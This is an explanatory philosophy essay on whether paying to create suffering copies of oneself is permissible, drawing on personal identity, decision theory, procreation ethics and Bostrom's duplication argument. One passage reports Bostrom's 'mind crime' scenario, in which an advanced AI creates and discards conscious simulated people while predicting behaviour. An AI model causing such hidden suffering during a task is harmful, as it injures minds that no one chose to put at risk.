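# Paying to create suffering copies of oneself: is it permissible?

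## What is the choice, and what would make it permissible?

Philosophers have long used imagined duplicates of people to test ideas about what a person is and what she has reason to care about. In one such case, a person can gain something by paying to create copies of herself that she knows will suffer. The case raises questions in ethics, because it involves creating minds that will be in pain, and in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Nobody can copy a human mind today, though some people who discuss the case expect that to change.

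In the standard form of the choice, called the copying offer, a person pays $100 and receives $1,000. In return, a machine makes ten copies of her, each of which is in severe pain for an hour and then ceases to exist. The person gains $900, and the world contains ten hours of severe pain that it otherwise wouldn't.

A copy here is a mind made to match another person's memories, character and mental state at a given moment. The original is the person the machine copies. The fork is the moment when the original and the copy begin to have different experiences. The offer has two versions, which differ in when the fork happens, and that timing makes a large difference.

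In the informed version, the machine makes the ten copies after the payer has chosen. Each copy remembers reading and accepting the terms, and learns that it is a copy. The payer never has to wonder whether she is a copy, because no copies exist while she is deciding.

In the uninformed version, the machine records the payer's state just before she chooses. If she pays, it starts each copy from that record. Each copy then reads what looks like the same offer, with the same memories and the same $100 in its pocket, and cannot tell whether it is the original. A copy will suffer the hour of pain whatever it answers. Their experiences diverge only after the choice, when the original collects the money and the ten copies do not.

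A contributor to the forum LessWrong called pallas posed a game with much the same structure. The original earns $10 for pressing a button marked "sim", which starts a thousand simulated copies of her, and $9 for pressing "not sim". Each copy faces the same two buttons and earns $2 or $1 respectively. Each player cares only about her own money, and because they are identical they all press the same button. Whether a player is the original or a copy, "sim" earns her a dollar more. Yet a player who presses "not sim" can infer that there are no copies and that she will leave with $9. If she presses "sim", she is one of 1,001 players, of whom one leaves with $10 and a thousand leave with $2, an average of about $2.01. One commenter asked whether players would still press "sim" if the copies got "a horrible punishment" instead of money. That change makes the game very close to the uninformed copying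 offer.

### Copies and identity

Calling a copy "the same person" is ambiguous, because philosophers distinguish qualitative identity, which is exact likeness, from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. Two new paperbacks of the same novel are qualitatively identical but are still two books. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) illustrates the distinction with a teletransporter that records a traveller's body on Earth, destroys it, and builds an exact replica on Mars out of new matter. If the machine leaves the traveller on Earth alive, there are two matching people, so at most one of them can be numerically identical to the person who stepped in. Parfit concluded that psychological continuity, rather than numerical identity, is what matters in survival.

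Philosophers have not settled the point. In a 2020 poll of 1,785 philosophers, reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 35% of those who answered thought that a person survives the teletransporter and 40% thought that she dies. For mind uploading, where a digital emulation replaces the brain, 27% answered "survival" and 54% "death". Someone who answers "death" presumably thinks that the replica is somebody else. On that view, ten other people would feel the pain in the copying offer, however much they resemble the payer.

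In the uninformed version, a copy may also not know which of the eleven people it is, even if it knows exactly how the machine works and that the original paid. Beliefs about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like, are called self-locating beliefs. *Questioning Self-Location*, by Adlam, gives the example of a sleeper whom an experimenter replaces with seven duplicates, each with hair dyed a different colour of the rainbow. On waking, each duplicate has to look in a mirror to find out which one it is. Many writers apply an indifference principle, which says that each duplicate should give every colour the same probability. Adlam argues that rationality does not require this or any other assignment when all the candidates exist in the same world. The dispute matters for pallas's game because a player should expect the average of $2.01 for herself only if she thinks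 she is equally likely to be any of the 1,001.

### Rational for whom, and permissible at all?

"Should I pay?" can mean either "Is it rational to pay?" or "Is it morally permissible to pay?" Paying is rational if it serves the payer's aims, given her beliefs. Whether it is permissible does not depend on her aims in that way, so paying could be rational and still wrong, just as a burglary can serve the burglar's aims and still be wrong.

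A commenter on pallas's post distinguished the two questions. The commenter wondered whether people should commit to simulating their ancestors in the future and giving each one a pleasant afterlife. Anyone who might be such a simulation could then look forward to one. Another commenter replied that deliberately simulating a world with so many unpleasant features would be cruel. The first granted that this was the best argument against the idea, but called it "a moral objection rather than a decision-theory objection" and thought the plan would still be rational for people who cared only about their own experiences.

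That last condition describes an agent who cares only about what happens to herself. In the informed version, her easy first answer is to pay, because she will be $900 richer and will not be any of the ten copies who feel the pain. The answer stops being easy if she holds that psychological continuity is what makes someone her future self. Another commenter on the same post pointed out that a simulation then has as much claim to be her continuation as the original has, even if each of them knows which it is.

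An impartial agent gives the same weight to everyone's welfare, including that of her copies. If she accepts the offer, she gains $900 in exchange for ten hours of severe pain, or $90 an hour, and the net gain is even smaller if the money comes from someone else. She would initially refuse, but her answer depends on what $900 can buy. If she could use the money to prevent a hundred hours of equally severe pain in a hospital, and she simply adds up welfare, she would have to accept the offer.

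Many moral theories forbid certain ways of treating people even when doing so would increase total welfare. In a PhilPapers survey, 56% of philosophers said no when asked whether one ought to push a man off a footbridge to save five people on the track below, and 22% said yes. But 63% would switch a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Both choices trade one life for five. A common explanation of the difference is that the man on the bridge is used as the means of rescue, whereas the death of the person on the side track is a side effect. So a philosopher who accepts the hospital sum may still want to know what the copies' pain is for. If the pain itself produces the benefit, the copying offer resembles the footbridge case, and the payer has also created the victims for that purpose.

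Anyone who defends paying must reject at least one of the critic's assumptions. She may deny that there are victims, either because simulations feel nothing or because an act can't wrong someone who would never have existed without it. She may deny that ten copies in exactly the same pain suffer ten times the harm of one. She may claim that the pain is her own to accept, as a patient accepts a painful operation. Or she may concede all of the harm and argue that something else outweighs it. These defences are independent of one another. A payer who regards the copies as strangers can still argue that some benefit outweighs their pain. Even if she regards them as herself, she could still be making a terrible bargain.

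### Why anyone would pay

People have offered three kinds of reason for creating copies that will suffer. The simplest is a direct gain, such as the $900 or labour. Cold Takes' *Imagining yourself as a digital person* describes a future in which simulated people make "temporary copies" of themselves, who help a "permanent" version with its work and then retire, and it discusses the worry that this is a bad deal for the copies. The scenario doesn't involve severe pain, but as in the copying offer, one version of a person keeps the benefit of what another went through. Knowledge would also be a direct gain, for instance if a patient had copies try a painful treatment before deciding whether to undergo it herself.

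A payer may instead hope to improve the odds that her own situation is a good one. The plan for simulated ancestors with afterlives is meant to improve everyone's prospects in this way. It requires the simulated people to suffer, because their lives have to feel like ordinary history, including illness and bereavement. Otherwise nobody living an ordinary life could suspect that she was one of them. A sceptic in the same discussion compared this to destroying the evidence for global warming, which would lower everybody's estimate of the chance of catastrophe without changing the climate. Whether the comparison is fair depends on whether creating copies changes the payer's own future or only what she has reason to believe about it.

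The remaining reasons come from other agents. A blackmailer might threaten to torture a thousand people unless the payer accepts the copying offer, or a perceptive patron might give prizes to people he expects to accept it. In these cases, paying secures something unrelated to the copies themselves. There may also be agents who reason as the payer does. If their choices reliably match hers, she learns what they will do by making her own decision, and some theorists think she ought to choose as though she were deciding for them too.

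### Three ways to judge a choice

Whether that last thought is sound depends on a dispute about rational choice. The usual illustration is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes an agent who faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. The opaque box contains the million if the predictor forecast that she would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that she would take both.

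Causal decision theory recommends the act whose effects the agent expects to be best. Nothing she does now can change the forecast. Taking both boxes gives her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. Either way she is $1,000 better off, so she should take both.

According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things are and will be. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever way people choose. On learning that she has taken one box, the agent can expect $990,000. On learning that she has taken both, she can expect $11,000, which is the certain $1,000 plus a one per cent chance of the million. On this theory, she should therefore take one box.

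Under policy-level choice, an agent follows the rule that would be best if everyone in her position followed it, judged before she learns which of those people she is. People whose rule is to take one box mostly find it full, so she should take one box. Armstrong (2011) developed one such theory, anthropic decision theory, for problems in which an agent may have copies, and claims only that following it secures certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory of choice. Under the closely related logical decision theories, as *Newcomb's Problem* explains, an agent should decide as though she were choosing the output of her own decision procedure. The forecast also depends on that output, so she takes one box.

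Causal theorists can accept much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it may be rational, before the predictor arrives, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though actually taking one box is irrational. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% of philosophers favored two boxes and 31% favored one. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports a wider gap among decision theorists, with 73% for two boxes and 21% for one, though only 48 of them responded.

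The uninformed copying offer is difficult for the same reason as Newcomb's problem. A person's decision to pay is evidence that she may be one of the copies, but it does not make her one.

### Can a simulated copy suffer?

A flesh-and-blood replica like the one Parfit imagined would presumably feel pain as the original does. Much of the discussion, however, concerns simulations, in which a computer runs a model of the payer's mind. These raise the moral problem only if a simulated mind could be conscious. If it could not, the payer's ten copies would feel nothing, and she would not harm them by creating them. The uninformed version of the case would also fail, since anyone who felt anything would know that she was the original.

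Expert opinion neither establishes the assumption nor rules it out. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people from digital minds research, AI research, philosophy, forecasting and related fields, whose median probability that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle was 90%. Support was lower in the PhilPapers poll of philosophers, where 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems would be conscious and 27% rejected it or leaned against it. The questions differ, because something possible in principle may never be built, and people who choose to study digital minds may be more likely than most to believe in them. Neither result justifies much confidence that simulations feel nothing. *Digital Minds*, a post on research priorities whose authors disagree about which theories of consciousness are plausible,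 concludes that the philosophy is too uncertain for anyone to dismiss the possibility of digital consciousness.

An impartial payer does not need to be sure that simulated copies feel pain to take their possible pain into account. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that they do, ten copies suffering for an hour each amount to one expected hour of severe pain. If she thinks the chance is one in a hundred, they amount to six minutes.

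## Is it wrong to create a mind that will suffer?

We assume here that the copies feel pain, and we set aside for now their resemblance to the payer. Each copy is then a new mind whose life begins when the machine starts it, however many years it seems to remember. Philosophers' work on the ethics of having children should therefore apply to it. In much of that work, the answer depends on whether a life as a whole is worth living, so we compare two forms of the offer. A short-lived copy exists only for its hour of severe pain, while a long-lived copy has the same hour followed by fifty good years. The other terms stay the same. In the sums below, we count the pain of ten copies as ten times the pain of one, though some philosophers reject this when the experiences are identical.

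### Adding up the welfare

Classical utilitarians think that the right act is the one that leads to the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, no matter whose it is. Let one unit be the badness of an hour of severe pain. A utilitarian should accept the offer when

V($1,000) + 10g > V($100) + 10 + C

where V is the most good the payer could do with a sum of money, g is the good in one copy's later years, and C is the good that the $1,000 would have done if whoever supplies it had kept it.

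For short-lived copies, g is zero. Suppose the supplier would have wasted the money, so C is also zero, and the payer can prevent an hour of equally severe pain for every $50. The left side is then 20 and the right side 12, so she should pay. If preventing an hour costs $100, the left side is 10 and the right side 11, so she should refuse. If the supplier would have used the money as well as she would, C equals V($1,000), and she should refuse whatever the prices are.

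If the copies live long lives, the good in those lives can far outweigh the pain. A copy that lives another fifty years, awake sixteen hours a day, has about 292,000 waking hours. Even if an hour of severe pain is as bad as a thousand ordinary good hours are good, each copy's later years contain about 292 times as much good as that hour contains bad. Counting the hour of pain as one unit, ten copies add roughly 2,900 units of good, before counting the money. A utilitarian should therefore pay the $100 even if she gets nothing back, unless the newcomers would make other people much worse off or the $100 could do more good elsewhere.

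A common objection to the verdict on short-lived copies is that benefits to some people cannot justify tormenting others. The utilitarian can reply that refusing also harms people, because the money would have prevented hospital patients' pain. I think most critics would take that reply seriously. But under the formula, enough trivial pleasures would also outweigh ten hours of torment, and in that case the utilitarian could not reply that refusing leaves patients in pain.

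A different difficulty with the verdict on long-lived copies is that it makes creating happy people a duty. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) quotes John Broome's example of road safety. The people saved by a safer road will have descendants, whose total well-being will usually be far greater than that of the survivors. If all of it counted, it would dominate any estimate of the road's value, but in practice nobody includes it.

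Suffering-focused views prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. On a moderate version, suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. On a strict version, no amount of happiness can make up for suffering as bad as torture. Both versions forbid the payer to create short-lived copies for an ordinary gain. Both permit it if the money prevents more torment than the machine causes, since even the strict version allows her to trade suffering against suffering. The versions differ on long-lived copies. On the numbers above, a moderate would have to give pain almost three hundred times its ordinary weight before refusing to create them, whereas a strict adherent would refuse however much happiness the copies would have.

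The strict version, however, is hard to reconcile with ordinary births. Many people at some point suffer an hour of severe pain, from a kidney stone or a difficult labour, and few conclude that their parents wronged them. Christopher Belshaw defends a related view, on which good things in a life can make up for bad ones only if the person desires the good things. Yet he accepts that it can be rational to have a debilitating operation to live longer. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, asks why good things should make up for bad ones within an existing person's life but not in the decision whether to start one, and finds no argument for the difference in Belshaw's article. On Belshaw's view, creating a long-lived copy may be easier to justify than creating a baby, because the copy wakes up already wanting to go on living.

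### Miserable lives and happy lives

Many people think it would be seriously wrong to have a child who will be miserable, but that nobody has a duty to have a child who will be happy. Philosophers call this pair of views the procreation asymmetry, which Jan Narveson first discussed in 1967. In Frick's formulation, the prospect that a life will not be worth living is a strong moral reason against creating it, but the prospect that it will be worth living is not, by itself, a moral reason to create it.

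The short-lived copy seems to be a plain case of a life not worth living. A payer could deny that this counts against creating it only by denying that people whose existence depends on her choice matter morally at all. David Heyd comes close to this when he gives moral standing only to the generation that decides whether to create others. McMahan replies that Heyd's view implies there is no reason not to create someone who will be in agony for decades with no means of dying, which McMahan finds impossible to believe. Belshaw argues more simply that if we would have a strong reason to end a life the moment it began, we have a reason not to begin it. So a payer who would stop the machine one minute into the hour should not have started it.

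It is unclear what kind of harm this is, because if the payer refuses, no copy exists to be better off. McMahan therefore calls the harm noncomparative, meaning that it is bad for the copy but not worse for it than never existing. Nebel, in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, defends the possibility that a miserable existence is worse for a person than never existing, even though a happy one isn't better. This dispute doesn't help justify the payment, since both philosophers recognise something bad for the copy.

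McMahan's ranking of reasons shows how her gain compares. Where the amounts of good and evil are equal, he puts the reasons in this order, from strongest to weakest:

1. not to inflict a harm that leaves someone worse off than she would have been
2. not to inflict a harm by creating someone
3. to confer a benefit that leaves someone better off than she would have been
4. to confer a benefit by creating someone

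The copies' pain falls under the second heading and the payer's $900 under the third. Her gain could therefore justify creating short-lived copies only if it exceeded their pain by some margin, which McMahan doesn't specify.

### How the good years count

The asymmetry is harder to apply to long-lived copies, because their lives contain both good and bad. If the pain counts against creating them and the good years count for nothing, the payer should refuse. But by the same reasoning, nearly every parent was wrong to have children, since any child will suffer at some point.

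In *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, McMahan (2009) pointed out that defenders of the asymmetry must assume that the goods in a new person's life can cancel the bads without giving anyone a reason to create that person. He thought this assumption "strikingly ad hoc" because, in choices about people who already exist, goods both cancel bads and give us reasons to act.

Frick defends the assumption with the example of a professional tennis player who considers a public match against an amateur. Losing would embarrass him, and winning would bring him no glory because everyone expects him to win. He is certain to lose some points, but that gives him no reason not to play, because he will win enough points to avoid losing the match. The points he wins give him no reason to play either, but he may play if he wants to raise money for charity. A payer who accepts this reasoning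 may create the long-lived copies for her $900. She may also refuse for no reason, which the utilitarian would not allow.

The tennis example shows that the assumption is coherent, but not why lives should work like matches. Frick argues that our reasons to give people well-being depend on their existing, much as our reasons to keep promises depend on our having made them. We have no reason to make promises merely in order to keep them, but we do have a reason not to make a promise we will have to break. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes this foundation, arguing that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons about people with reasons about states of affairs. In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) find his account more plausible than its predecessors but do not accept it as it stands.

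McMahan now prefers a weaker asymmetry: there is some moral reason to create happy people, but a much stronger one not to create miserable people, so the good in a new life must exceed the bad by a substantial margin. Fifty good years would presumably outweigh one hour of suffering by enough. He also thinks that later goods compensate for earlier evils only if the sufferer has close enough psychological ties to the person who enjoys them. A baby has very weak ties to the adult it becomes, but a copy is an adult from its first moment and will keep its memories and plans after the hour ends, so this condition supports the payer's case.

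Because of this margin, McMahan's view implies that it would be wrong to create a copy who has the hour of torment and then just enough good days to make life barely worth living, and worse to create a hundred. Creating enough of these copies would be worse than creating a single short-lived copy who feels only pain, even though each of the many would have a life worth living. Gustaf Arrhenius named this kind of result a Sadistic Conclusion. McMahan believes there are arguments that his view avoids it, but acknowledges that the view has serious problems.

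### Could the copies have been better off?

A defender of payment can also argue that the long-lived copies owe their existence to the offer. If the payer had refused, they would have had neither the pain nor the fifty good years. Hanser's *Harming and Procreating* attributes to Derek Parfit the claim that a choice does not harm someone in the morally relevant sense if she has a life worth living and would not have existed otherwise.

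This creates a difficulty that Parfit called the non-identity problem. Frick illustrates it with a woman who can conceive now and have a moderately happy child, or conceive later and have a different child, who will be very happy. She would lose nothing by waiting. Almost everyone thinks she ought to wait, yet if she doesn't, the child she has cannot complain that waiting would have been better for it. So either an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off, or a very common judgment is mistaken. The defence that the child is no worse off fails for short-lived copies, since their lives are not worth living.

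It also assumes that the copy could not exist without the pain. Frick distinguishes genetic conditions that a person could not have existed without from those that she might have lacked. If a child's disease comes from the sperm that formed her, avoiding it would have meant having a different child. But a machine that can start a copy and torture it for an hour can presumably start the same copy without torturing it.

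The machine's operator has three options: make the copy with the pain, make it without the pain, or make no copy. Because a painless copy is possible, the pain leaves the copy worse off than it might have been, which puts it at the top of McMahan's ranking. McMahan explicitly sets such three-option cases aside when he discusses noncomparative harm. The payer can use the non-identity defence only if her choice is between accepting the whole deal and refusing it. If she could have given up her $900 to get painless copies, she is in the same position as the operator.

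### Harm without consent

Seana Shiffrin's 1999 argument against treating procreation as innocent gives the good years much less weight in justifying the pain. In her central example, a rich man called Wealthy wants to give money to the people of a nearby island, who are already comfortable. He can't land there or talk to them, so he drops gold cubes worth $5 million each from a plane. One cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man admits that he is better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks Wealthy has done something seriously objectionable. She contrasts him with a rescuer who prevents a greater harm by breaking an unconscious driver's arm to pull her out of a car about to explode. Wealthy's gold gives the injured man only what Shiffrin calls a pure benefit, a good that does not remove or prevent any harm.

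Creating a person can't save her from anything, since she would not otherwise exist. The long-lived copy's fifty years are therefore a pure benefit, and the payer has less excuse than Wealthy, who took care not to hit anyone with the gold he dropped. Short-lived copies receive no such benefit.

Frick offers two replies in defense of parents. First, he suspects that the driver's case differs from the islander's because the driver is unconscious and cannot have a view about her rescue. To test this, he imagines a surgeon in a distant country who amputates a conscious person's hand by remote control, without asking, to save her leg. The surgeon prevents a greater harm, yet the act still seems wrong, which suggests that we object to overriding someone's will. Nobody has a will to override before she exists, so parents don't wrong their child in this way by creating her. Frick's second reply uses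 David DeGrazia's distinction between imposing a harm and exposing someone to it. Parents who send a child to school expose her to bullying, illness and humiliation, but they don't inflict these things.

I think both replies work better for parents than for the payer. A copy cannot consent to its own creation, but it is a competent adult, so the operator could wake it and ask before starting the pain. Whether the payer's own agreement, which the copy may remember giving, can replace the copy's answer is a separate question. The pain is also the scheduled result of starting the machine, not an ordinary hazard of being alive.

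The payer might try to make the offer more like the rescue. Suppose the operator wakes the copy and offers it a choice between an hour of pain followed by fifty years of life, and ceasing to exist now. Almost any copy with a good life ahead would choose the hour, and the pain would then save it from death. But this doesn't excuse the pain if the operator could let the copy live without it, because the operator has then extracted consent by threatening to kill someone it created for the purpose.

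### Using the copies

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. The copying offer seems to violate this rule, though the trolley cases suggest that how clearly it does so depends on what the pain is for. An operator that sells data about how people respond to torture needs the pain. If the operator just has a crude way of starting copies, the pain is a by-product. In both cases, the payer agrees to the copies' existence for the money.

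Having a selfish reason to create someone can't be enough to make it wrong. Frick quotes James Lenman, who calls the wish for children "a selfish sort of sentiment", but a peculiar one, because it is partly a wish to have somebody to love. The payer lacks that wish, and her plan succeeds just as well if nothing good ever happens to the copies. If she insists on the fifty years as a condition of the deal, it is harder to argue that she treats them *merely* as a means, and the objection is then to the hour itself.

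A suffering copy would be used against its will, because it has the payer's desires and so will want the pain to stop. If it were changed to welcome the pain, it would no longer be a copy. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses Steve Petersen's thought experiment about a "Person-o-matic", a machine that produces artificial persons to order. Petersen argues that it is permissible to make people whose greatest desire is to serve us, but this argument doesn't cover a copy that wants its pain to stop.

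T. M. Scanlon's contractualism gives a more exact test than the word "merely". An act is permissible if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and a person can't reasonably reject a principle for burdening them when every alternative would burden others much more. Each short-lived copy can object to an hour of torment, while the payer can object only to losing $900, so the copies can reasonably reject a principle that lets her pay. Frick uses the same test to defend ordinary parents, but he discounts a miserable child's complaint by how unlikely such a child was. The copies' complaint can't be discounted in this way because their pain is certain.

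The hospital case is less one-sided. If the $900 would spare a single patient ten hours of equally intense pain, her burden is greater than any one copy's, and she could object to a principle that forbade payment. Contractualists who still want to reject the offer need to give weight to how the pain comes about as well as how much each person bears.

### When someone else runs the machine

The guilt of the operator who tortures the copies doesn't reduce the payer's, just as a hired arsonist's guilt doesn't reduce the client's. The payer may object that she only signed a contract, and Frick's account of exposure seems to support her, because it includes harms that come about through other people's actions. But she is like parents who pay bullies to hurt their child, rather than parents who send the child to a school where there are bullies. Her contract specifies the pain, and the operator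 inflicts it because she signed.

Her responsibility is harder to assess if the pain would occur without her. Suppose the machine can run only ten copies a day and other customers are waiting. If she declines, someone else may take her place, and ten copies of that person will suffer instead. If the probability of this is q, her acceptance adds 10(1 − q) expected hours of pain. When q is 0.9, she gets $900 for one expected hour of added pain, compared with $90 an hour in the original offer. A utilitarian who would give the money to a hospital then has a much stronger case for accepting.

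People who believe that taking part in a wrong is itself wrong will not accept this. A soldier who joins a firing squad that already has enough rifles still helps to kill the prisoner. The payer is also more than a minor participant. The operator hands over far more than it collects, so it is presumably buying something from her, most likely access to her mind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that governments should consider banning attempts to simulate a living person without her consent. Under such a law, the operator would need her consent to make these copies. The queue would reduce her effect on the total amount of suffering, but her own copies still could not be made to suffer without her permission.

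### Minds in computers

Few of these arguments depend on what the copy is made of. In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that simulates people with fully functioning brains to study how they react to torture. He considers this horrific if the simulated people are conscious, and he argues that a perfect simulation of a human brain would be. In his view, moral status comes from consciousness, so it would be wrong to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. He asks readers who doubt this to suppose that we are simulated, and to consider whether people in the universe running our simulation would be entitled to kill five of us to save one of themselves. He also finds it somewhat implausible that brief simulations count for less because they are brief. If he is right, the payer cannot dismiss the copies' suffering because the copies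 are short-lived.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "mind crime" for harm that an advanced AI might do to minds inside its own computations. An AI could run detailed models of people to predict human behaviour, and if the models were conscious, it might create and discard them in enormous numbers. This suffering could occur without anyone wanting it. The copying offer is a small-scale version, made worse because the payer knows about the pain beforehand.

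In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposed that when it is unclear whether a simulation feels anything, researchers should assume that an emulated brain could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. A copy of a human would then receive the protections due to a human. This rule is stricter than the expected-value reasoning that lets a payer give less weight to the copies' pain because she doubts they feel it.

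Thomas Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial suffering*, calls for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it, which would rule out the experiment. He fears an explosion of suffering in machines. The ban would cover long-lived copies as well as short-lived ones, so it goes well beyond what the asymmetry supports. It is easier to justify as a precaution, since someone who creates a new kind of mind may not be able to promise it fifty good years. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) holds that the case for caution is even stronger than Metzinger's argument alone would make it. If general intelligence tends over time to undermine the species that has it, then conscious machines with general intelligence might be prone to the conditions that make them suffer. That depends on a large conjecture about evolution. By contrast, *Questioning the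 Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's case, as he formulated it, rests on a category error.

Saad and Bradley (2022), in *Digital suffering*, propose a less drastic approach. They would create advanced digital systems only when we can tell from their functional states what they experience, and then monitor the systems to keep them out of states that indicate suffering. They use the "dancing qualia" argument to connect function with experience. Imagine a switch that moves part of someone's thinking back and forth between neurons and a chip that does the same job. If the chip produced different experiences, her experience would change with every flick of the switch without her ever noticing, which is hard to believe. Brain emulations suit this approach especially well because they reproduce the functional organisation of a brain whose experiences we already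 understand.

In 2022 Saad and Bradley took this as a moral reason to prioritise emulation over other routes to digital minds. In their later paper, *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, however, they doubt that there is any morally acceptable way to develop AI through emulations. They consider what a company would need to do to make sure that a hypothetical emulation called Emma was safe. Saving backups of Emma might reduce the risk of wrongfully destroying her, but it would not guarantee that she doesn't suffer in the states that the company or its users put her into. The later paper gives reasons to expect that developers would have trouble avoiding suffering in an emulation, even with the 2022 proposal for recognising it.

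*Artificial Persons* (2026) sets out another piece of advice, to build only systems that are clearly conscious, if that is possible, or clearly not, so that no one has to guess at their moral status. But a faithful copy of a person is about as good a candidate for clear consciousness as a computer system could be, and if the copy is clearly conscious, paying to make it suffer is harder to justify.

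*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests minimum standards for the digital minds that society allows to exist. They should be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and express a desire to leave their circumstances. If operators also had to grant requests to leave, most copies would presumably leave within the first minute of the hour.

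## Does an exact duplicate's suffering add to the suffering in the world?

The calculations so far assume that ten copies in pain are ten times as bad as one. A payer might object if the copies are exact duplicates, whose experiences feel the same in every way. If repeating the same painful experience adds no suffering, then ten such copies are no worse than one, and if that experience had already occurred before she paid, repeating it would do no harm.

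Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, named the two positions on this question. He imagines two brains that are identical down to the last atom, each of which would produce a conscious experience if the other did not exist. Duplication is the view that the two brains have two experiences that feel exactly alike, while Unification is the view that they have a single experience with two physical bases. The number of people is a separate question, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two people might share one experience.

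Bostrom argues that the dispute is about more than how to count, even though both sides agree on the physical facts. He says the two views have different implications for how to act and what to believe, and that these implications are part of what the views mean.

### Bostrom's arguments for Duplication

Suppose someone is deciding whether to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Duplication is true, the copy adds a second severe pain, which is a strong moral reason not to make it. If Unification is true, the amount of pain stays the same, so someone who cares only about pleasure and pain has no reason to object. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone would be any less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed elsewhere.

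Unification also gives an odd result if two operators run the same hour of agony at the same time. Each can truthfully say that the pain would have existed without her, yet nobody would have suffered if both had refused. A defender of Unification can hold them jointly responsible, as we do with a firing squad, but then "my copy added nothing" is a weaker excuse than it first seems.

Bostrom's second argument starts from the size of the universe:

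1. Astronomical data suggest that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many planets.
2. Random physical processes have some chance, however small, of producing a human brain in any given state.
3. In an infinite universe, every possible human brain state therefore occurs somewhere, with probability one, whatever anyone does.
4. If Unification is true, nobody can then add any pain or pleasure to the world, because every possible experience already exists.
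5. But people can affect what experiences there are, so we should reject Unification.

A defender of Unification can reply that the universe may be finite, and Bostrom acknowledged in 2006 that the question was still open. But this reply makes the wrongness of torture depend on the geometry of space. Duplication also has a problem if the universe is infinite, because ten more hours of pain don't change a total that is already infinite. Its supporters need a better way to compare infinite worlds than adding up the pain in each. They can at least say that the ten hours are extra, which a defender of Unification cannot.

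Bostrom's third argument concerns evidence. Astronomers measure the faint radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a large enough universe, a few observers will read 3.1 degrees by fluke. He argues that our reading is still good evidence because, if the true figure is 2.7, far more observers will read 2.7 than 3.1. Under Unification, each exact experience occurs only once, so the fluke readings would be as common as the accurate ones. He allows that a believer in Unification might explain the evidence differently, but expects that explanation to be less natural.

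He also appeals to intuition. If Unification were true, he says, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state that occurs nowhere else, and stop at 10:34, when it reached a state that another brain had already been in. This argument is less persuasive, since a defender of Unification could say that your brain still has the experience at 10:34 but shares it with the other brain.

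Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification in the literature, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same inputs. A surgeon swaps small matching parts until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of the brains at the start, no single swap moves you across the table, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff infers that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that each lump of matter has its own experience throughout, wherever we say "you" are.

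### Fractions of an experience

If copying a mind creates a second experience, there should be some point at which it begins. To find it, Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines one built from copper wires that runs a mind along with its simulated surroundings. He then divides it in four steps:

1. Current flows along each wire as usual.
2. We imagine a plane running down the middle of each wire, which no current crosses.
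3. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation into that plane.
4. Someone pulls the two halves apart.

There is one experience at step 1, and by Duplication there are two after step 4. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and step 4 only moves apart two halves that already work independently, so the second experience must begin at step 3. Before that step, current blocked in the upper half of a wire would flow through the lower half, but afterwards each half would respond only to its own inputs.

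The insulation can also be added gradually. If someone insulates one component at a time, the second experience begins to appear once a large enough part of the machine is running twice, and it appears in fragments, each of them complete. If she instead puts a leaky insulator everywhere at once and slowly makes it less leaky, no part of the experience doubles before any other. Bostrom thinks that the whole experience can then exist to a degree, so that there might be 1.78 experiences.

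The same puzzle arises for a single computer made of unreliable parts. Suppose each logic gate gives the correct output 99% of the time, and in one run every gate happens to be correct. Perfectly reliable gates would produce an experience, whereas purely random gates that happened to give the same outputs would only mimic one. Bostrom finds a sharp cut-off between these extremes implausible, so he suggests that a machine somewhere in the middle might produce, say, 0.85 of a mind. Its pain would feel just as bad, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person suffers instead of two. He argues that this problem gives us no reason to reject Duplication, since it arises without any copying.

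On this view, if each of the payer's ten copies ran as 0.3 of a mind, they would suffer three hours in total instead of ten, although each would scream just as loudly. It is hard to believe that choosing less reliable hardware would be kinder to her copies. Bostrom considers the alternative that there is no fact about whether an unreliable run produces an experience, but thinks we could then use fractions to make an imprecise concept more precise.

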